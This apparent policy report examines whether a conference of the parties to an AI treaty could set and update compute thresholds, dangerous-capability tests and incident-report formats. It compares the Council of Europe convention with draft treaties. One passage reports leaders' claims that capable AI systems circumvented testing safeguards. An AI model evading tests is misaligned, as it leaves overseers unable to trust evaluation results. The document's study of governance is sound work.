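# Can the conference of the parties to an international AI treaty adopt, amend and enforce technical standards?

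## What a conference of the parties is and what AI standards it would handle

A conference of the parties, or COP, is the regular meeting of all the states bound by a treaty. The yearly climate summit is the best known, but the treaties on chemical weapons, endangered species, mercury and hazardous waste each have one. The member states use it to review how the treaty is working and to make the decisions the treaty leaves to them. Some of those decisions are technical, such as which chemicals a factory must declare. No conference yet sets worldwide technical standards for artificial intelligence, though a growing number of governments have asked for common standards, and some have asked for a body to write them.

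### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Governments negotiate the text of a treaty and then sign it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of the law on this subject, a state that has signed but not ratified must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but does not yet have to follow its rules. It takes on that duty when it ratifies, which means formally accepting the treaty as binding. Ratification usually requires approval at home first. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must vote in favour before the president can ratify. A state that did not sign can generally join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Only states that have ratified or acceded are parties. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1998 but never ratified it, so it attended the protocol's meetings as an observer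 and had no obligation under it to cut emissions.

A state that ratifies a treaty may not be bound by it right away, because most treaties enter into force only after a certain number of states have ratified. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 ratifications, opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions requires ratification by 44 named states. Several of them, including the United States and China, have still not ratified, so the treaty is not in force thirty years later. Setting this requirement would be difficult for an AI treaty because a handful of states host most of the leading developers. If the treaty needed only a few ratifications, it could enter into force without those states, but if it named them, any one of them could block it.

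### The conference and the bodies around it

The conference of the parties handles the political part of running a treaty once it is in force. It typically meets for a week or two, every year or every few years, and its members are delegations acting on instructions from their governments. It has the powers the treaty gives it, not those of a parliament. The name varies by treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a Conference of the States Parties, and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer, has a Meeting of the Parties.

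Between sessions, a permanent staff called the secretariat collects national reports, circulates proposals and organises the next meeting, but it has no vote. Committees and expert panels, known as subsidiary bodies, prepare decisions or help carry them out. Some treaties add an executive council, a smaller group of states that decides matters between full conferences.

The chemical weapons regime has all of these. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five international security arrangements to find lessons for AI. It describes how the chemical weapons conference, which represents 193 member states, elects a 41-member Executive Council, while a Director-General manages daily operations and inspectors can visit any member state. Other arrangements in the paper have much less structure. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention hold review conferences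 where they discuss new science, but they have no formal inspection process. The START treaties on nuclear arsenals had no conference, only a joint commission of American and Russian officials who decided by consensus. An AI agreement between two powers could be set up the same way. A conference becomes useful when many states have to agree on details and on later changes to them.

The detail usually goes in an annex, which is legally part of the treaty but which the parties can often change more easily than the main text. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the main text defines a chemical weapon by purpose, so the ban covers any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, including newly invented ones. An annex lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine much of what companies must declare and what inspectors check. This division lets the ban stay the same for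 decades while the parties update the lists as new compounds become important.

### Three standards for AI

The main text of an AI treaty on the same pattern might require each party to ensure that developers on its territory assess and control the risk of catastrophic harm. Annexes would then hold the technical standards, which are detailed, testable rules. These could include a training-compute threshold, a required test for dangerous capabilities and an incident-report format, which go out of date in different ways.

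A compute threshold is a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Crossing it might oblige a developer to notify its government, or to submit to inspection, or to stop. For a large language model, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training run. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, but not the 10²⁶ reporting threshold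 in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked.

Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the relation between the two changes. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve each year the compute that a given capability requires. A capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when the conference set its threshold there would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, an eighth as much, and a developer could legally build it without crossing the threshold. Conversely, as chips get cheaper, more unremarkable models cross the threshold and regulators receive more notifications than they can handle. Developers also spend compute on generating synthetic training data and on further training after the main run, and a counting rule that ignores this will undercount. The EU's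 legislators anticipated some of these problems and gave the European Commission the power to change the figure without reopening the Act.

A test for dangerous capabilities examines the model itself. The standard might require measuring, before release, how much a model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a defended computer network unaided. To be usable across countries, the standard has to specify the tasks, the tools and number of attempts the model gets, whether its safeguards are on or off, and the score that triggers a further duty. Nearly all of these details can become outdated. Once leading models solve every task, the test no longer distinguishes between them. If the tasks leak into training data, a high score may reflect memorization. New tools can also raise the score of a model that was judged harmless six months earlier.

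Models can also undermine the test. In September 2026 more than twenty leaders wrote, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards. Treaty annexes are normally public, which is not a problem for a list of chemicals, but publishing test tasks would spoil them. An annex would therefore probably have to fix the method and leave the tasks to a body that can keep them confidential.

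An incident-report format, the most modest of the three, sets out what a developer or government must report when something goes wrong: the system involved, what it did, how severe the harm was or could have been, what the developer has done about it, who receives the report and how soon. The format needs revision when incidents fit none of its categories, or when its severity scale turns out to give minor incidents and near-disasters the same rating. It should change less often than a compute threshold, and keeping it constant allows reports to be compared from one year to the next.

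The duty to assess catastrophic risk still applies after all of these changes, much as the ban on chemical weapons still applies to a new compound. But AI is changing faster than the technologies older treaties covered. Wasil and colleagues note that New START also had to adapt to hypersonic weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention to synthetic biology. They conclude that AI may need governing bodies that adapt quickly and have strong technical expertise of their own. In June 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that the technology was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

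### What it would take for the conference to be effective

An effective conference can decide on a standard, can do so before the standard is out of date, and changes how the states and companies that matter behave.

A body's ability to decide depends on both its legal powers and its voting rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its control lists. Blocked updates can leave a body with outdated lists even if it has excellent experts.

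Whether a conference can update a standard in time depends on the whole process from proposal to legal effect, including how its decisions enter into force. If a threshold stays useful for eighteen months and the process takes three years, every version is obsolete before it binds anyone. A conference that meets yearly can still update standards in time, but it has little time to spare if a proposal misses a session.

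Changed behaviour is the hardest to establish. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran a weapons programme until defectors exposed it. AI adds a further difficulty because treaties bind states, but companies build most AI systems. A party has to turn the standard into domestic law or licence conditions and then make its developers comply. "The states and companies that matter" will differ somewhat by standard. For a compute threshold, they are the developers able to train the largest models and the states that host the data centres. An incident-report format needs wider membership because failures can appear wherever people use the model.

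These aims conflict, because a leading AI state may not join a treaty that lets a majority decide quickly, but requiring every leading state's agreement may prevent the parties from deciding anything in time.

### The politics in late 2026

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted the framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight, and asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He also wanted it to include common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).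 Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Security Council a day later that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. The framework need not be a treaty, and a Secretary-General can ask states to negotiate but cannot make them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline falls during his successor's term.

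Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron had hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with technical standards that "keep pace" with what the models can do. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also includes publishing non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and aligning incident classification. So two of the three example standards already have some diplomatic support, but the third, the compute threshold, appears in neither the Paris text nor Guterres's list.

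The Paris Call is a political declaration, with no ratification and no parties in the legal sense, and its wording and signers differ between versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's copy, dated a day later, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. It also includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, a word missing from the Canadian version. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The signers agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for sharing incident information would help, and did not create a body to write the standards they want.

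The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, and the declaration set no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The September call published by Finland, backed by leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), had gone further on institutions by raising the possibility of a UN-backed body to set safety standards (Hindustan Times, 2026, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). But that same week President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). His own September agreement with AI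 executives dealt mainly with self-regulation (The Brussels Times, 2026, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

Companies have meanwhile kept making their own promises. LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" for responsible development. Google had not been among the first Paris signers. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles after a meeting with King Charles III. A conference of the parties exists so far only in a narrower setting, under the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024.

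## What the AI treaties signed or drafted so far let the parties decide

The Council of Europe's AI convention was the first binding treaty on AI that governments signed, and its text shows how much they were willing to let a conference of the parties decide. The convention has not entered into force, so the conference does not exist yet. Researchers have drafted treaties that go much further. These drafts centre on limits on training compute, and those that specify who may change the limits give that power to a small council and its technical staff rather than to a conference of all the parties.

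### General duties and no technical annex

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, includes every EU member but is separate from the EU. It opened its framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, after negotiations that included the EU and eleven states outside the Council, among them the United States, Canada and Japan. The convention aims to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has 36 articles and no technical annex, and it contains no compute threshold, named test or incident-report format (Council of Europe, 2024).

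The convention also covers less than a treaty on frontier models would need to. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine to take other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Article 3 also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model still in training would therefore usually be exempt, whatever its size, even though a compute threshold has to apply during training.

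Article 12, on reliability, comes closest to covering technical standards, though it does not mention them. Each party must take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems, and these could include requirements on quality and security. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the commentary accompanying the treaty, says that technical standards can give people shared expectations of a system and offer guidance on risks where regulations are too general. The drafters wanted an open and inclusive process for developing such standards, but they named no organisation to write them and gave the conference no part in the work.

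A government could meet its duty under Article 12 of the convention by adopting an existing international standard, writing its own, or relying on industry agreements. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, which has its own standards. Another party could use quite different tests and also comply.

The same is true of Article 16, on risk management. It obliges parties to require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". Each party also assesses for itself whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. The drafters wanted a uniform approach to identifying risks but considered each party best placed to make the regulatory choices. That flexibility probably made it easier for countries with very different legal systems to sign. It also leaves the conference without a common measure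 for judging whether a party's testing is good enough.

### What the conference could do

Under Article 23, the parties consult periodically to identify problems in applying the convention, consider adding to it or amending it, exchange information on legal and technological developments, and help settle disputes amicably. They can also make specific recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention. The drafters noted that these recommendations are not legally binding, although parties should take them into account in good faith.

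The conference could, for example, recommend that every party require a particular test of a model's hacking ability before a developer releases it. A government that disliked the test could consider the recommendation and then decline to follow it. The recommendation might still have some effect, because phrases such as "adequate quality and security" are vague, and a national regulator or court interpreting them could turn to a reading that all the parties had endorsed.

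The convention sets no timetable for meetings. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the conference whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the organisation's Committee of Ministers asks. The explanatory report describes this power more narrowly, as though the Secretary General could convene the conference only on such a request. The treaty text prevails over the report, but neither guarantees the yearly session that a body updating technical standards would need.

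The parties must adopt rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force. Those rules will govern how the conference takes its other decisions, so any one party can block a voting rule it opposes. The conference has no scientific committee, but it may propose to the Committee of Ministers ways of obtaining expert help.

Article 24 gives the conference one power that resembles standard-setting. Each party must report to it within two years of joining, and periodically after that, in a format the conference determines. The conference could use that format to ask every government which tests it requires, for which systems and with what results, which would at least make the differences between countries visible. However, governments write these reports about the measures they have taken, whereas the incident reports described earlier come from whoever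 built or ran the system that failed and have to arrive within days or weeks.

The parties themselves check compliance. Under Article 26, each must set up or designate at least one independent and impartial oversight body with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. The drafters accepted that such a body could be part of a government department, provided it is separate enough from the people it oversees. The convention creates no international inspectors. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, under Article 29 they must negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose. They can bring the dispute to the conference if both agree, but the conference can only advise them.

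### Following one amendment through Article 28

If the convention were in force, the conference might want to add an annex requiring developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

1. The conference agrees on a proposal under its own rules of procedure. A single party or the Committee of Ministers could also have proposed the annex, in which case the conference would give an opinion on it.
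2. The Secretary General sends the proposal to all the parties.
3. The Committee of Ministers, in which the foreign ministers of the 46 member states or their deputies sit, considers the text. It may approve the annex but does not have to, and Article 28 sets no deadline.
4. If the Committee approves, the parties receive the text for acceptance.
5. The annex enters into force on the thirtieth day after every party has notified its acceptance.

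The Committee's role is awkward for a treaty meant to attract parties worldwide. A member state that never ratified the convention would have a say over the annex, while Canada or Japan, if they ratified, would have no seat on the Committee and could influence the annex only through the conference.

The last step is the hardest, because a party can block the annex by never replying. The difficulty grows with membership. If each party had a 95 per cent chance of accepting within two years, and each decided independently, five parties would all accept with a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. For twenty-one parties, the number of current signatories, the probability would be 0.95²¹, or about 34 per cent. Governments watch one another, so the true odds would differ, but a convention with many parties would still be harder to amend than one with few. By contrast, a party can leave about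 four months after giving notice.

The drafters argued that unanimity lets all parties take part equally and keeps the convention uniform. Uniformity is useful because a developer would face the same reporting rule in every member country. But lowering the figure from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ a year later would mean repeating the whole procedure. The drafters also intended Article 28 mainly for fairly minor procedural or technical changes, the kind AI standards would need most often.

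They expected major changes to take the form of a protocol, a further treaty linked to the convention, and the preamble allows for additional instruments on specific issues. This is probably the more realistic way to add technical standards to the convention. Governments could write a supplementary protocol that binds only the states that ratify it, so that one reluctant party could not stop the others. They could also give the protocol an annex with a quicker procedure for updates. The drawbacks are that different parties would have different rules, and that governments would have to negotiate and ratify another treaty before anything took effect.

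### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The EU was the first to ratify the convention, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). By September the convention had 21 signatures, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), and Switzerland was still discussing ratification. In late October the Dutch government's treaty database still listed 21 signatures and one ratification (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). No other signatory appears to have ratified since.

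Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member, so four more are needed, including three from member states. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, including the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Andorra and San Marino. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed in its own name, though any could.

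The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fourth missing ratification arrived before the end of December 2026, that date would be 1 April 2027. The conference would then have until April 2028 to agree on its rules of procedure, and the first national reports would be due by April 2029.

Some websites nevertheless describe the convention as in force or about to be. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) carries an August 2025 update stating that the treaty had enough ratifications and would enter into force that November. It lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified, but the United Kingdom and Norway had only signed, and France had done neither.

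Entry into force would not by itself make the United States or China, the two states that matter most for frontier AI, a party. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified. China has not signed, and because it took no part in the negotiations, Article 31 allows it to join only if the Committee of Ministers invites it with the unanimous consent of the parties.

### A threshold that the United States and China control

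Researchers' drafts, by contrast, start with the leading AI powers and a numerical limit. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

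The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Further training of an existing model has a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP. By 2025, developers had already trained dozens of models above the main limit and released many of them publicly, and the stricter limit is meant to stop others from improving those models substantially. Scher and colleagues set the main limit slightly below the compute used to train strong models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and describe their numbers as best guesses that need more study.

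The draft also limits hardware. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, an Nvidia processor common in AI data centres, has to be in a facility open to monitoring. This limit and the training thresholds depend on each other, because the time a training run takes is

t = F ÷ (n × s × u)

where F is the total number of operations, n the number of chips, s the operations each chip can perform per second, and u the share of that speed achieved in practice. Sixteen H100s working at 8-bit precision and half their maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the prohibition only very slowly. If the authorities lowered the prohibition to 10²³ FLOP, however, the same cluster would reach it in about ten weeks. A body that can change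 the training threshold needs to be able to change the chip limit too.

Article III of the draft gives both tasks to a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General. An Executive Council oversees the body and at first has only two members, the United States and China. The council appoints the Director-General and can recall them. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The article names the council and the technical body as the coalition's only organs, so there is no conference of the parties.

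The Director-General can act alone in an emergency. If researchers found a training method that cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to keep the prohibition equally strict. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that compute requirements fall this much about once a year on average, and their draft restricts AI research partly for that reason. If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could impose the new threshold at once, but it would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Article III does not address whether the Director-General could impose it again after it lapsed.

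The procedure for ordinary changes is less clear. In Article III the technical body "proposes" changes to definitions and safeguards, which suggests that the council has to approve them. In Article IV it "may modify" the training thresholds, following the process in Article III. The notes to the draft describe technical decisions that take effect unless vetoed. If one of the two governments did not respond to a proposed threshold, perhaps because its officials disagreed, the
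change would fail if the council had to approve it but take effect if the council could only veto it. Negotiators would have to choose between these rules, because a treaty meant to work between rivals has to specify what happens when one of them does not respond.

Other countries would be bound by thresholds they have no vote on. The council can admit new members and invite selected parties to its debates. Every party also sends a representative to the division that defines restricted research, though changes there go through the same Article III process. Even individual runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be most responsive if few parties have to consent to a change, an argument that is relevant to voting rules in general. Their design could plausibly allow a threshold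 to be updated within days. But it would stop working whenever the United States and China fell out, and the thirty-day power would then keep a new threshold in force for only a month.

### A council majority, with a conference to review the treaty

Another draft treaty appeared online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Under *Article XIV*, the Technical Secretariat of the treaty's agency may change specific definitions and methods of implementation with a majority vote of an Executive Council. Changing the purpose of an article or the voting procedures requires a formal amendment.

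A majority rule removes the veto that each council member has in Scher and colleagues' agreement, so one hostile government could not block changes to the technical rules. But the two classes of change can be hard to tell apart. Raising a compute threshold a thousandfold changes only a number, yet it could mean that a ban on dangerous training no longer forbids anything. Opponents would call that a change of purpose, the council majority would call it a new definition, and Article XIV does not name anyone to settle the dispute.

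Paragraphs 4 and 5 appear to set different tests for a formal amendment. Any party may propose one, and it goes forward if at least a third of the parties support considering it. Under paragraph 4, all the parties must accept an amendment to the main body of the treaty, "with no negative votes". Under paragraph 5, if the Executive Council recommends a proposal, it counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A government that never replies would therefore block an amendment under paragraph 4 but not under paragraph 5.

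Paragraphs 4 and 5 fit together best if paragraph 5 is a shortcut. Every party normally has to accept an amendment expressly, but if the council recommends it, 90 days of silence count as acceptance. One could instead confine paragraph 5 to lesser changes, but it would then add little, because the secretariat and the council can already make those under paragraph 1. The words "with no negative votes" could also mean that abstaining is enough even under paragraph 4. On any of these readings, one objection defeats the amendment.

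The confusion may come from the drafters' model, the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its amendment article has an almost identical 90-day rule, but only for administrative and technical changes, mostly to the annexes. Amendments to the main text go to a special conference, where a single vote against defeats them. If a state objects to a technical change, the next regular conference can still decide the matter. The drafters' Article XIV doesn't limit its 90-day rule to technical changes or let a conference overcome an objection. A government that needs its parliament's approval might also find 90 days too short and reject an amendment to gain time.

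This draft has a conference of the parties, which meets in Geneva three years after the treaty enters into force, and every three years after that, to review whether the treaty is achieving its purposes. Article XIV gives it no power to change a threshold or adopt an amendment. It would also meet too rarely to manage technical detail. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, it would fall to a twenty-seventh between conferences. The conference could still give countries outside the council a place to ask how the council has used its powers.

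### Two drafts with other arrangements

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a simpler agreement. Its main provision bans the development of AI systems using more than an agreed amount of compute. The parties would also commit to negotiating an international agency to enforce the ban. Governments could therefore agree on a cap before settling who runs the agency. But the cap might need changing before they had finished negotiating the agency, which would be best placed to advise on it.

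Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and proposed a conditional treaty. Exceeding its compute threshold would trigger audits of a developer's models, information security and governance rather than an automatic ban. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

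An outdated threshold does less damage in this design than in a ban. If it is too low, some harmless models are audited unnecessarily. If auditors find a serious danger in a model above the threshold, they can respond whatever the exact figure. A threshold that is too high would still let dangerous models escape scrutiny. The hardest decision is also about a particular model, and experts who have examined that model make it. Governments would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an unacceptable risk, or accept the institutes' judgement when a pause could cost one of their own companies a lot of money.

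The three texts with the most developed rules for making changes distribute the main powers as follows.

| Power | Council of Europe convention | Scher and colleagues | Treaty containing *Article XIV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a technical change | A party, the conference or the Committee of Ministers | The technical body, through its Director-General | The Technical Secretariat |
| Agreeing to it | The Committee of Ministers, then every party | The United States and China, each with a veto | A majority of the Executive Council |
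| Acting in an emergency | No special power | The Director-General, for thirty days | No special power in Article XIV |
| Role of the conference | Makes non-binding recommendations, sets the format of national reports, proposes amendments | No conference | Reviews the treaty every three years |

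## Choosing which rules the conference may change and whom its decisions bind

The negotiators of an AI treaty have to settle which rules the conference may change without going back to national parliaments, and what legal effect those changes have. A decision can bind governments under international law but have no force in a domestic court when someone sues a developer.

### The main text, the annexes and the technical body

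Negotiators can put a rule in the treaty's main text, in an annex, or in documents that the treaty authorizes a technical body to maintain. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, notes that changes to a main text mostly need ratification. Annexes that list substances, species and other items that need regular updating commonly have faster procedures, under which silence counts as acceptance or a state can opt out. A technical body can act even faster because it does not have to wait for the conference to meet.

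Where a rule belongs depends on how quickly it goes out of date and how much changing it would alter the political bargain. Governments will want to control anything that determines which companies face a duty or how heavy that duty is, but they have less reason to vote on the layout of a form. This suggests roughly the following division for the three example standards.

| Standard | Main text | Annex | Technical body |
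|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Duty to notify above a threshold | The figure, and what counts towards it | Methods for estimating FLOP from chips and running time |
| Dangerous-capability test | Duty to test before release | The capabilities, the test conditions and the result that triggers further duties | The confidential tasks, and the score that matches that result |
| Incident-report format | Duty to report serious incidents | What counts as serious, who receives the report and how soon | The form, its categories and its severity codes |

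The compute threshold needs changing too often to be in the treaty's main text, but it determines which developers the treaty covers, so the conference should vote on it. The conference should also vote on the rules for counting compute, because a technical body that could rewrite them could change who is covered without changing the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data for it. If the threshold is 10²⁶, the model is below it when only training counts, but above it, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, when generating the data counts too.

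The capability test has to be divided between two levels, because its tasks must stay confidential. The score that triggers further duties is harder to place, because 60 per cent on harder new tasks shows more capability than 60 per cent on the old ones. If the annex fixed the score, every new set of tasks would tighten or loosen the rule. The annex could instead describe the result in words, for example that a model substantially raises a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, and the technical body could work out the matching score for each set of tasks. "Substantially" leaves the experts considerable discretion, so the conference would need a way to overrule them.

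The technical body can decide almost everything about the incident form, since adding a category puts little burden on developers and a poor choice is easy to reverse. Governments will care much more about the deadline and whether foreign officials learn of a failure in a sensitive system.

Some states may still fear that the conference will use its power over an annex to remake the treaty, a problem that Article XIV left open. The main text could limit how far the conference may move the compute threshold before states have to ratify again. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a threshold that keeps pace will reach a tenfold limit in about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3) and a hundredfold limit in a little over four. The limit therefore has to be wide to be useful, but a wider limit would give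 these states less reassurance.

### When a conference's decision is law

Conferences of the parties are fairly recent. Fitzmaurice (2023) traces them to the environmental treaties that followed the 1972 Stockholm conference, when governments wanted more efficient and flexible ways to manage agreements. *Autonomous institutional arrangements in multilateral environmental agreements* (Churchill and Ulfstein, 2000) described the conferences, with their secretariats and committees, as a little-noticed phenomenon. They were more than diplomatic meetings but were not intergovernmental organisations in the traditional sense. Churchill and Ulfstein called them autonomous because they are distinct from their member states and have their own law-making powers and compliance procedures.

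The conference's law-making powers are the contentious ones. On the classical view, a treaty binds a state because the state agreed to it, and a conference that adds obligations later seems to bypass that agreement. Some scholars of environmental treaties reply that law develops through continuous interaction between states as well as through formal consent, and that this interaction can help build legitimacy for a conference's decisions even within a system based on consent. Scott sees less of a conflict, and argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that the innovations in these treaties push at the boundaries of the law without departing significantly from the principle of consent.

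The interactional account may explain why governments often follow decisions they never formally accepted. It is less useful against a reluctant party to an AI treaty, which will ask where it agreed to a particular compute threshold.

The legal effect of a conference's decision depends primarily on the treaty and any rules of procedure, according to Conclusion 11 of the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). That text contains the thirteen conclusions the International Law Commission adopted in 2018 on how later agreements and practice affect a treaty's meaning. A decision may also embody a "subsequent agreement" under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, which is an agreement the parties reach after concluding the treaty about how to interpret or apply it. Anyone interpreting the treaty must take such an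 agreement into account, though it need not be binding.

A conference decision counts as a subsequent agreement only if the parties agree in substance, and consensus does not prove that they do. A delegation can let a decision pass while rejecting its content. In 2002 the biodiversity conference adopted guiding principles on invasive species even though Australia maintained a formal objection. The International Law Commission concluded that a decision cannot be a subsequent agreement when a party objects in this way. The Commission contrasts this case with a 1991 decision by the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, who specified that the treaty's ban covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as humans. The treaty's wording was already broad enough to allow that reading.

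A conference may also make a decision without interpreting the treaty. For example, the parties to the tobacco control convention once listed taxes and licence fees as options that governments "could consider using" to pay for regulation. They implicitly accepted that those options were compatible with the treaty, but did not oblige anyone to choose one. Conclusion 7 adds a further limit by presuming that parties who agree on a treaty's meaning intend to interpret the treaty, not to amend it.

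The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, had dealt with the same problem in 2014, in Australia's case against Japan's whaling in the Antarctic. The whaling convention lets governments permit the killing of whales for scientific research. Australia relied partly on resolutions calling for non-lethal methods, passed by the International Whaling Commission, the regular meeting of the convention's member states. The Court held that the commission's recommendations are not binding, but may be relevant to interpreting the convention if adopted by consensus or unanimously. Many of the resolutions had passed without Japan's support, so they did not show an agreement that included Japan. Japan still had a duty to cooperate with the commission and should have given due regard to its recommendations. It lost mainly because its programme's design did not fit its stated scientific aims.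 Japan left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice endorsed the Commission's approach in an advisory opinion on climate change. The court said that a conference's decisions may create binding obligations when the treaty provides for this. It gave the example of Article 4(8) of the Paris Agreement, which requires parties communicating their climate plans to provide information "in accordance with" the conference's decisions. Decisions may also count as subsequent agreements, provided the parties agree in substance.

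Article 4(8) of the Paris Agreement would be a good model for a clause on incident reports. If an AI treaty's main text required parties to report in accordance with the conference's decisions, that one sentence could make every later version of the format binding. The Kyoto Protocol used looser wording, letting its parties adopt "rules" for emissions trading, and according to Opinio Juris' *The Oxford Guide to Treaties Symposium* (2012), it was not entirely clear whether those rules were legally binding.

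The Court then used conference decisions to identify 1.5°C as the parties' agreed primary temperature goal, although the Paris Agreement refers only to "pursuing efforts" towards it. Sebastián Rioseco and Tejas Rao, in Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025), ask where interpretation ends and amendment begins. They point out that the Court did not explain how to recognise agreement in substance, and that states sometimes accept a decision they partly dislike to avoid halting the whole negotiation. Such states could be bound by more than they thought they had accepted. Rioseco and Rao expect longer arguments over wording as a result, and perhaps clauses denying that a decision expresses agreement in substance. Either would be a serious problem for an AI conference trying to update a test before it goes out of date.

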